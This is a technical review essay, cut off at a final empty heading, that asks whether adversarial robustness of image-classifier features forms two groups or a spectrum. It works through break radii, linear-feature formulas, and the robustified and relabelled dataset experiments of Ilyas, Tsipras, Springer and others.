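# Whether feature robustness in neural networks is a spectrum or a binary split

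## How features were first divided into robust and non-robust

A feature is robust if it still predicts the right label after someone makes a small change to the input, chosen to do the most damage. The idea comes from image classification, where a network assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Since 2019, researchers have commonly divided the features that classifiers rely on into robust and non-robust. This division comes largely from a single paper, which supplied the definitions and two supporting experiments. The experiments did not settle whether the two kinds are separate groups or only the two ends of one scale.

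### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's prediction at will by altering an image in ways no person would notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified adversarial examples made for the first, even when they had a different number of layers or different training images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it cannot be specific to deep networks.

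Defining a "small" change requires a norm, which measures the size of the change, and a radius, which is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps out of 255. An attacker may also concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, so there is no simple conversion between radii in different norms.

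The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower its average loss L, a measure of error. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

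Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those with ℓ2 norm at most ε. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and pulls the image back if it has left the allowed set. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Robustness measured with PGD is an upper estimate, since a stronger attack could only lower it.

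An "ε-robust network" is a network adversarially trained at radius ε. This training does not guarantee that the network resists every perturbation within that radius. A standard network has ε = 0.

The representation layer is the network's second-to-last layer. Its outputs feed a final linear layer, which weights them to score each class. The activation of a single neuron in the representation layer is a function from images to numbers, which makes it the typical example of a feature.

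### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers. They work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1 (the extension to more is straightforward), and rescale every feature to mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

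$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

The largest ρ for which this holds is the feature's usefulness. (If the correlation is negative, −f is the useful feature.) A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives an adversary who picks the worst allowed perturbation separately for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

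A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An adversary can make such a feature point away from the correct label on average.

A classifier in this framework is a weighted sum of features. Standard training puts weight on any feature that correlates with the label because its loss, unlike that of adversarial training, does not account for robustness.

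Usefulness (ρ) and robust usefulness (γ) are both real numbers. Features divide into two groups only when someone sets a threshold at γ = 0, and almost any population of features, clustered or evenly spread, will fall on both sides of a threshold. Which side a feature falls on also depends on the norm and radius ε that define the allowed perturbations Δ. At ε = 0, robust usefulness equals usefulness, and as ε grows it can only fall or stay level, because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one. If we call the smallest radius at which it reaches zero the feature's break radius, then a feature that is non-robust at ℓ2 radius 0.5 has a break radius below 0.5, which could be 0.05 or 0.45.

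A year earlier, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had built a clean split between robust and non-robust features into a toy dataset. One input coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean η in the direction of the label. The strong coordinate has usefulness 0.9 and each weak one about η. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every coordinate by ε, which reduces these values to 0.9 − ε and η − ε. With d = 10,000, a mean of η = 0.03 is enough for the average of the weak coordinates to classify more than 99% of inputs correctly. The only break radii are then 0.03 and 0.9. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this data has at most 19% accuracy against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η.

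### The robustified training set

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for photographs by trying to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then training a network on the result in the ordinary way. Nobody can list the features of a photograph collection, so they used an adversarially trained network and counted whatever its representation layer computes as robust. The network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, trained at ℓ2 radius 0.5 with seven PGD steps per image.

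For each training image x they drew another training image at random. They altered this second image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its activations in the representation layer came close to those of x, that is, they minimised

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

where g maps an image to the representation layer and x_r is the image under alteration. The finished image takes the label of x. The starting image has no connection with that label, so whatever the optimisation leaves alone should say nothing about it. (This is an assumption: it requires that features outside the chosen network stay put while the pixels change.) Finally they trained a fresh standard network on the rebuilt images and tested it on the original test set. As a control they did the same with a standard network supplying g. Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies:

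| Training | Clean images | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training thus gives a fairly robust network on suitable images, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But 48% is still well below 82%. Part of the gap comes from a mismatch between rebuilt and natural images, since the same network reaches 62% at radius 0.25 on test images rebuilt in the same way.

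In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustified images still contain non-robust features. In their replication, with ℓ∞ perturbations, the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy at radius 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They checked each successful attack against an ensemble of networks trained in the same way from different random starts. If an attack also shifts the ensemble's output, it has probably altered a feature of the data and not just exploited a weakness specific to one network. At 8/255, only about 10% of the successful attacks left the ensemble's output nearly unchanged. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, and suggest that this is because robust features are partly made of non-robust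 ones.

If that is right, nobody can separate robust and non-robust features by editing images, and a feature built from parts of unequal robustness is hard to classify as one or the other. But the evidence concerns attacks and does not show that individual features have intermediate robustness. Crawford and colleagues write that adversarial examples probably lie on a continuous spectrum, but their spectrum runs from attacks that manipulate features to attacks that exploit blind spots, not from robust features to non-robust ones.

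### The relabelled adversarial training set

The second dataset reverses the aim and tries to leave non-robust features as the only useful guide to the labels. Its construction is simple:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed shift (each class goes to the next one on the list).
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to the target class, within ℓ2 radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes.
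4. Store the altered image under the target label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images alone, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, the stored images look like the originals with wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "cat". Yet the new network classified clean CIFAR-10 images with 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed shift. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively. Networks trained on the original data reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on Restricted ImageNet.

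A perturbation within the radius is too small to reverse a robust feature, so a dog labelled "cat" still has the robust features of a dog. If the new network nevertheless recognises real cats, it must have learned about them from the perturbations. With random targets, it could have learned partly from robust features, because a perturbation can push them slightly towards the target (robust feature leakage). The fixed shift largely rules this out, because the robust features then point consistently to the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do badly on the true labels.

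Ilyas and colleagues checked which signal the network had learned. The network trained on shifted targets scored 43.7% against the true labels and 16.2% against the shifted ones. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% against the true labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones.

Other researchers have replicated the result. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reimplemented the experiment successfully, and that no attempt at replication failed. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five medical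 datasets at ℓ∞ radius 4/255 and did better than guessing on all of them. On PathMNIST, for example, they obtained 59%, where guessing gives 11%. Their definition differs slightly because they aim the perturbation at the loss of the whole network and then see which features flip, while Ilyas and colleagues aim it at the feature itself.

So networks learn some useful features that fail within these radii. But the CIFAR-10 experiments compare only a standard network with one trained at a radius of 0.5, and two points are too few to show how break radii are distributed. If break radii clustered tightly around 0.1 and 2, some useful features would fail within 0.5 and others would survive. The same would be true if they were spread evenly from 0 to 2, and both datasets could come out much the same in either case.

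### What Ilyas and colleagues claimed

Their central premise is that robust and non-robust features both exist and both help standard classification. The argument requires only that there are some features of each kind, although their phrase about disentangling "these two sets of features" is easy to read as a claim that the sets are natural groups.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to six invited comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples can never be mere bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. Nakkiran had built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing about real images, and they accept these as bugs. They also accept a point from Goh's work on linear features, that a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one would count as non-robust under the definitions. The shifted-target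 experiment is evidence against this explanation of their results, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn the wrong classes.

Engstrom and colleagues take no position in their reply on whether features fall cleanly into two groups. If anything, they lean towards finer grading. They welcome a more fine-grained definition of features and call a more precise framework an important direction for future work. They already score whole layers on a continuous scale, dividing the distance a small perturbation can move a layer's output by the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, two older standard networks, are almost as robust by this measure as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

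The mathematical part of the 2019 paper is graded as well. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud, and describe the model as containing a dichotomy between robust and non-robust features. Yet the extra loss that an adversary causes there is a sum with one term for each direction i of the input space:

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1$$

where σ_i is the variance of the data in that direction and C sets how heavily the adversary pays for large perturbations. The term shrinks smoothly as the variance grows, so a direction can be fragile to any degree. Two groups appear only if the variances themselves come in two groups.

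Later researchers have often assumed this division. *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes a method that gives each unit of a network a continuous score for how much noise it tolerates, then uses a threshold to divide the units into robust and non-robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds the division into its synthetic data, which contain strong robust features and a larger number of weak non-robust ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites two refinements, neither of which concerns how robustness is distributed across features. One found that only a subset of non-robust features drives adversarial predictions, and the other found that non-robust features help only under supervised training.

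Whether feature robustness is binary or a spectrum depends on how the break radii of a network's useful features are distributed. It is binary if the threshold Ilyas and colleagues used falls in a gap between two groups of features, and a spectrum if the threshold cuts through a continuous range.

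## How a feature's robustness depends on the perturbation radius

Every useful feature stops predicting the label once an adversary can change the input enough. The perturbation radius at which this happens is the feature's break radius. For features that are linear in the pixels, the break radius has a simple formula, so we can work out which observations would show whether features form two separate groups or a spectrum.

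### The break radius

A feature's robust usefulness at radius ε, written γ(ε), equals its usefulness ρ at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows, since a larger radius only adds to the allowed perturbations. For a useful feature, γ must reach zero at some radius, called its break radius, because an adversary with no limit can push the feature to its lowest value on every input with label +1 and to its highest value on every input with label −1. A feature with mean zero and variance one takes both negative and positive values, so this makes its correlation with the label negative. At any chosen ε, the useful features with a break radius larger than ε count as robust and the rest as non-robust.

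A feature's robust usefulness can fall suddenly or steadily as the perturbation radius grows. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct data in which every coordinate but the last is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary fixed rule turns these signs into the label. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ. The rule depends only on signs, so no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 1 affects it. Its robust usefulness stays at 1 up to that radius and then collapses, while that of the last coordinate falls linearly, reaching zero at δ. Each feature still has a single break radius, so the shape of its curve is not evidence for either a binary split or a spectrum.

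Prach and Lampert also prove that learning such a rule requires a training set whose size grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With too few examples, any learner's robust accuracy, averaged over the possible rules, stays below 51%. A network that fails at some radius may therefore have failed to learn features that are robust at that radius.

The break radius describes a feature's average behaviour over a dataset. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses a similar term, *maximum safe radius*, which applies to a single image, and uses "feature" to mean a group of the image's input dimensions.

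### Linear features

Take a linear feature f(x) = w·x, scaled as before to mean zero and variance one. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, whatever the image. The most an adversary can take away is the maximum of w·δ over all perturbations of size ε, which is ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. So

$$\gamma(\varepsilon) = \rho - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_* \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{break radius} = \frac{\rho}{\|w\|_*}$$

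Goh (2019) derived this decomposition in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. The dual norm is also ℓ2 if the adversary's limit is in the ℓ2 norm, and it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, if the limit is in the ℓ∞ norm.

The formula becomes simpler still for principal components, the perpendicular directions in pixel space that statisticians rank by how much the images vary along them. If the images have standard deviation σ along a unit vector u, the unit-variance feature is u·x/σ. Its weights have ℓ2 length 1/σ, so its ℓ2 break radius is ρσ. Three features with the same usefulness, ρ = 0.3, can then behave quite differently:

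| σ | Break radius | γ at ε = 0.25 | γ at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 (robust) | 0.20 (robust) |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 (robust) | −0.20 (non-robust) |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.95 (non-robust) | −2.20 (non-robust) |

The middle feature is robust at one of the two radii and not at the other, although the data and the feature stay the same. At ε = 0.05 all three features would be robust, and at ε = 2 none would be.

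When the two classes are equally common, ρσ is half the distance between the class means along u. An adversary who can move every image that far can make the two means equal. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the break radius, ρσ, cannot exceed σ. A direction along which images barely vary therefore cannot give a robust linear feature, however well it predicts the label.

Low-variance directions carry information. Prach and Lampert projected CIFAR-10 onto directions that hold only a tiny part of its variance, and still trained accurate (though not robust) classifiers on the result. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) reports that linear classifiers put large weights on many low-variance components. This is expected, because a component with standard deviation σ needs a weight proportional to 1/σ to influence the output as much as the others. Leaving out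 the low-variance components made the classifiers much more robust and reduced their accuracy only slightly.

### Goh's two ways to build a useful non-robust feature

Goh applied the formula to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. He took the singular vectors of the data (the principal components, if the data have mean zero) and plotted the usefulness of each against its robustness to an ℓ2 adversary. The high-frequency features, which respond to fine patterns, were both less useful and less robust. The plot contained no useful but fragile features. He then made some by combining existing ones.

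Adding up many weak features can produce one that is useful but not robust. Goh took all the features below a robustness threshold, multiplied each by the sign of its correlation with the label, and summed them. Suppose k uncorrelated features each have usefulness r and standard deviation σ. Their sum, rescaled to variance one, has usefulness r√k and ℓ2 break radius rσ√k. With 100 features at r = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, both rise tenfold, usefulness from 0.05 to 0.5 and the break radius from 0.01 to 0.1, which is still far below the radius of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

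The other way is to mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. For example, the feature with σ = 5 in the table has a break radius of 1.5. Adding an equal amount of an uncorrelated feature with σ = 0.2 and zero usefulness, then rescaling, gives a mixture with usefulness 0.21 and a break radius of 0.06. Goh regards this as a flaw in the definition of robust usefulness, since the predictive part of the mixture is as robust as before. The shifted-target experiment is evidence against mixtures with useless parts as the explanation for what networks learn, but it does not rule out mixtures of two useful parts.

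Mixing also makes it harder to interpret any measured spread of break radii. As the fragile feature grows from zero to half of the mixture, the mixture's break radius takes every value from 1.5 down to 0.06, so two directions in the data are enough to produce a continuum of features. A neuron in the representation layer combines many directions, so neurons could have evenly spread break radii even if the underlying directions fell into two sharply separate groups.

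### Models that assume two groups

In the example used earlier, the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong coordinate with an ℓ∞ break radius of 0.9 and 10,000 weak ones, each with a break radius of 0.03. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarially training a linear classifier on such data, at a radius of at least twice the weak coordinates' mean η, gives every weak coordinate a weight of exactly zero. The weak coordinates drop out together because they have the same mean.

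Suppose instead that the means of the weak coordinates run evenly from 0 to 0.06. Their average is still 0.03, so a classifier that averages the weak coordinates has the same output distribution as before, and the adversary can shift that output by the same amount. Its accuracy on either dataset is therefore 99.9% on clean inputs, 84% at radius 0.02, 50% at 0.03 and 16% at 0.04. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the weak coordinates share one break radius or have thousands of different ones.

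In the original data, the weak coordinates all stop being robust at the same radius, 0.03. In the altered data, a quarter of them are non-robust at radius 0.015 and half at 0.03. A classifier can use this variation by averaging only the stronger half of the coordinates. Its accuracy is then 99.9% on clean inputs and 86% at radius 0.03, where averaging all the coordinates is no better than guessing.

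Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse the general case, in which each coordinate i has its own mean μᵢ. They call a coordinate non-robust when |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the boundary between robust and non-robust depends on the radius by definition. They treat training as a game between an adversary and a classifier, and prove that at equilibrium (where neither can gain by changing its choice) the classifier gives the non-robust coordinates no weight. But if the two sides alternate best replies, the weights on non-robust coordinates can switch sign every round and never settle. Practical training takes small steps instead of full best replies, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a network trained at radius ε contains only features that are robust at that radius.

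Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on real images, using a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Each pixel is a feature, and by their estimate it helps against an ℓ∞ adversary only if its correlation with the label is at least ε. They used ε = 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Standard training put weight even on weakly correlated pixels, whereas adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. The sum of the absolute weights, which is the dual norm in the formula above, fell from 41.1 to 13.7. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the threshold to the adversary's strength. It would appear even if the pixels' correlations had no gap there.

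Most later theory still divides features into robust and non-robust groups. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes that robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense, and proves that standard training mainly learns the non-robust ones. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use a more flexible model that divides the input into blocks, each with its own variance and sensitivity to attack. There can be two blocks, one strong and one weak, or one block per dimension, with variances that fall off smoothly by a power law, as they do in natural images. Given enough data, every kind of adversarial training performs equally well with a single block, so the choice of method matters only if features differ, though they don't have to fall into two distinct groups.

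### Gradual change in networks does not prove a spectrum of features

"Robustness is a spectrum" can mean that a single feature loses its usefulness gradually as ε grows, that different features have widely spread break radii, or that networks change gradually as their training radius grows. Only a spread of break radii would show that features do not fall into two groups. Gradual decline would not show this, because the usefulness of every linear feature falls in a straight line as ε grows, even in the data of Tsipras and colleagues, where the features do form two groups.

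Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii of 0, 20/255, 80/255 and 320/255 (about 0, 0.08, 0.31 and 1.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.2% to 91.8%, 88.4% and 75.8%. This gradual decline can arise with only two break radii, because training can shift weight smoothly from one fixed group of features to the other. It therefore doesn't establish that a larger radius removes a few more features each time, in order of their break radii.

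The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues gives an example. They prove that, up to some limiting radius, adversarial training learns the true class means but replaces the variance s of the data in each direction with

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ is zero for standard training and grows with the training radius. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by this learned variance. Now take data with just two coordinates. The robust one has mean 1 in the direction of the label and variance 1, and the fragile one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both are equally useful (ρ ≈ 0.71), and their ℓ2 break radii are 1 and 0.1. The formula then gives:

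| 1/λ | Weight on fragile coordinate, relative to robust one | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 90.2% | 28% |
| 0.03 | 2.0 | 88.0% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 86.1% | 66% |

Clean accuracy falls gradually and robust accuracy rises, much as in real networks, yet no feature in these data has an intermediate break radius. The argument would still hold if each coordinate were replaced by a large group of similar ones. A smooth series of networks is equally compatible with a continuum of features and with features that fall into two groups.

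How smoothly a model changes with the radius also depends on the training method. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) tracks the coefficients of a linear regression on a diabetes dataset over 200 values of the radius. Under an ℓ∞ adversary, many coefficients become exactly zero, as they do with the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. Under an ℓ2 adversary, the result resembles ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, but the coefficients change more abruptly than the slowly decaying ones in ridge regression. Ribeiro (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proves that when a model has more parameters than data points, adversarial training can return the same solution for every radius below a threshold. That solution is the smallest set of coefficients, measured by overall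 size, that fits the data perfectly.

A sudden change isn't good evidence for two groups either. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes a small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. When 30 features had amplitude 6.0 and 70 had amplitude 0.2, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones in all four settings tested. That split matched one in the data. But in another experiment, all 100 features had the same distribution, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training. The paper attributes this to distinct classes of feature, but the data in that experiment had none. A network with limited room may keep some features and drop others that are just as robust.

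### The order of features depends on the norm

The same feature can be among the most robust under one norm and among the least robust under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, demonstrate this with the data of Tsipras and colleagues. The linear formula gives the break radii for the example with 10,000 weak coordinates of mean 0.03:

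| Feature | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong coordinate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The average of the weak coordinates | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |

Under ℓ∞ the strong coordinate is 30 times as robust as the average, but under the other two norms the average is more robust. An ℓ∞ adversary can move each of the 10,000 weak coordinates by the full radius, while an ℓ1 adversary has to divide a fixed total among them. A single weak coordinate has a break radius of 0.03 under all three norms, so the reversal comes entirely from the averaging.

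Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier on these data has an average error of at least 50% across an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 2η and an ℓ1 adversary with radius 2. They also find that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation at once usually make 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained against a single kind. Two features with well-separated break radii under ℓ2 may have similar break radii under ℓ∞, or break in the opposite order, so a gap or a continuum found under one norm may not exist under another.

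## Test images rebuilt from networks trained at different radii

Ilyas and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained at ℓ2 radius 0.5, and tested nothing in between. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained networks at ten radii from 0 to 1 and rebuilt the test images from each one. A standard network did best on the images rebuilt from the network trained at a radius of only 1/32. Either a spectrum of features or two groups of features can produce this pattern.

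### How the rebuilt test sets work

Springer and colleagues rebuilt test images using the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robustified training set. For each radius ε, they took randomly chosen starting images and altered each one until an ε-robust network represented it much like a test image. They gave each altered image the label of that test image, then tested other networks on the results. Because the starting images were chosen at random, a network can beat chance only by responding to something the alterations added. Springer and colleagues conclude that if a second network classifies the rebuilt images well, it must use features that are the same as, or very similar to, those of the network used to rebuild them.

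The experiments used ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and smaller ResNet-20 networks on ImageNet-9, a 64-by-64-pixel version of the nine animal classes in Restricted ImageNet. The lower radii are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they presumably do, a change of ℓ2 length 1/32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about a seventh of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

The table gives the accuracies on the rebuilt images. The robust network is one trained at radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for ImageNet-9.

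| Radius used for rebuilding | CIFAR-10, standard network | CIFAR-10, robust network | ImageNet-9, standard network | ImageNet-9, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 9.9% | 51.9% | 41.9% |
| 1/256 | 77.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 42.1% |
| 1/128 | 81.4% | 10.0% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| 1/64 | 82.2% | 10.0% | 75.5% | 42.5% |
| 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% | 76.3% | 44.1% |
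| 1/8 | 79.0% | 44.5% | 72.1% | 46.1% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% | 63.4% | 49.0% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 47.2% | 56.0% |
| Original test images | 94.1% | 86.5% | 94.8% | 82.9% |

On both datasets the standard network's accuracy rises steeply, peaks at radius 1/32 and then falls. Accuracy is low at radius 0, even though those images were rebuilt from another standard network. Springer and colleagues infer that two standard networks share rather few of their features, and that robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) is consistent with this. It found that adversarially trained networks of different architectures are largely unaffected by the same changes to an image, whereas a standard and an adversarially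 trained network have fewer such changes in common.

A network trained at a small radius is easy to perturb, so gradient descent can match its representation while hardly changing the starting image. To a person, a CIFAR-10 image rebuilt at radius 1/32 still looks like the starting image with the wrong label. The robust network also classifies it by the starting image, so its accuracy is 10%, which is chance. As the radius grows, the rebuilding has to change the image more, until the change also affects the robust network's classifications. At radius 1/2, its accuracy is 86.5%, the same as on the original images, probably because the images were rebuilt from this same network.

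Springer and colleagues describe every test set with ε above 0 as one in which only robust features are useful. For the set with ε = 1/32, "robust" can only mean robust at about that radius. These features carry enough information for a standard network to reach 83.7% accuracy, but they are nearly useless to a network trained at ε = 0.5. Most of them would count as non-robust under the definition that Ilyas and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10.

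### Two groups of features can produce the same curves

Springer and colleagues suggest that networks ignore more of the useful features as the training radius increases, including some that are robust at smaller radii. If so, some features must have intermediate break radii, although the accuracies are also consistent with there being no such features.

Take the two-coordinate data used earlier, in which the robust coordinate has a break radius of 1 and the fragile one 0.1. Add coordinates that are always zero in the data. Standard training never changes the weights on these, because they never affect the loss, so each network keeps whatever random weights it began with. An adversary can exploit such weights, so adversarial training at any radius removes them. For a linear network with weights w, rebuilding an image x from a starting image x₀ gives

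$$x_r = x_0 + \frac{w\cdot x - w\cdot x_0}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Suppose the leftover weights of a standard network are together as large as its weight on the fragile coordinate, and lie in different directions for different networks. The accuracies on rebuilt images are then as follows (guessing gives 50%, and the robust network is the one in the last row):

| Network used for rebuilding | Weight on fragile coordinate, relative to robust one | Standard network | Robust network |
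|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with leftover weights | 10 | 74% | 52% |
| Trained at a radius close to 0 | 10 | 92% | 55% |
| Trained at a larger radius | 3.9 | 85% | 63% |
| Larger still | 2.0 | 79% | 78% |
| Largest | 0.87 | 76% | 86% |

Much as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard network's accuracy rises sharply and then falls, while the robust network's accuracy climbs gradually from near chance to its level on ordinary data. This happens even though the useful features have only two break radii. The sharp rise comes from removing weaknesses peculiar to one network, and the fall comes from gradually shifting weight between two fixed features.

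Real networks seem to have weaknesses of this kind. Crawford and colleagues also applied their ensemble check to attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network. At ℓ∞ radius 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks moved the ensemble's output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. So the smallest successful perturbations mostly exploit weaknesses that other networks do not share, and a network trained to resist small perturbations would lose these weaknesses first.

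### Three types of feature

Springer and colleagues designed the rebuilt test sets mainly to find out what non-robust features respond to. They distinguish three types:

- **Type A** features are robust and usually respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the shape of a dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small but predictive parts of those same patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
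- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the robust patterns.

They hypothesize that standard networks learn many Type B features, which they call entangled with robust ones. If so, adversarial perturbations look like noise but act on parts of meaningful patterns.

To test this, they trained a network to rely only on non-robust features, using relabelled adversarial images like those of Ilyas and colleagues. From each CIFAR-10 training image they made ten altered copies within ℓ2 radius 0.5, one aimed at each class, and labelled each copy with its target class. On ImageNet-9 they made one copy per image, with a random target. The CIFAR-10 network reached 46.8% accuracy on the original test images.

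The network was then tested on the robustified images. If it had learned only non-robust features and the images contained only robust ones, it should have scored no better than chance (10% on CIFAR-10), unless some of its features respond to parts of the robust patterns. It scored at least 21.4% on every CIFAR-10 set.

As a control, Springer and colleagues trained another network with fixed-shift targets, which make the robust features point to the wrong class. A network that learned to use those features would do worse than chance on robustified test images, so they attribute any accuracy above chance to Type B features.

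| Radius used for rebuilding | CIFAR-10, non-robust features only | CIFAR-10, control | ImageNet-9, non-robust features only | ImageNet-9, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 1/128 | 26.1% | 14.6% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| 1/32 | 26.2% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| 1/8 | 22.6% | 11.0% | 24.2% | 23.6% |
| 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
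| 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

If Type B features are common, intermediate break radii are easy to explain. Suppose a pattern has 100 parts in perpendicular directions, and the two class means lie 0.12 apart along each. A linear feature that responds to one part has an ℓ2 break radius of 0.06, half that distance. A feature that responds equally to j parts has a break radius of 0.06√j, which is 0.19 for ten parts and 0.6 for all 100. A network could have features with almost any break radius between 0.06 and 0.6, depending on how much of the pattern each one covers. But the experiment doesn't show that networks learn features of every size, and they might learn only single parts and whole patterns.

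### Robust feature leakage

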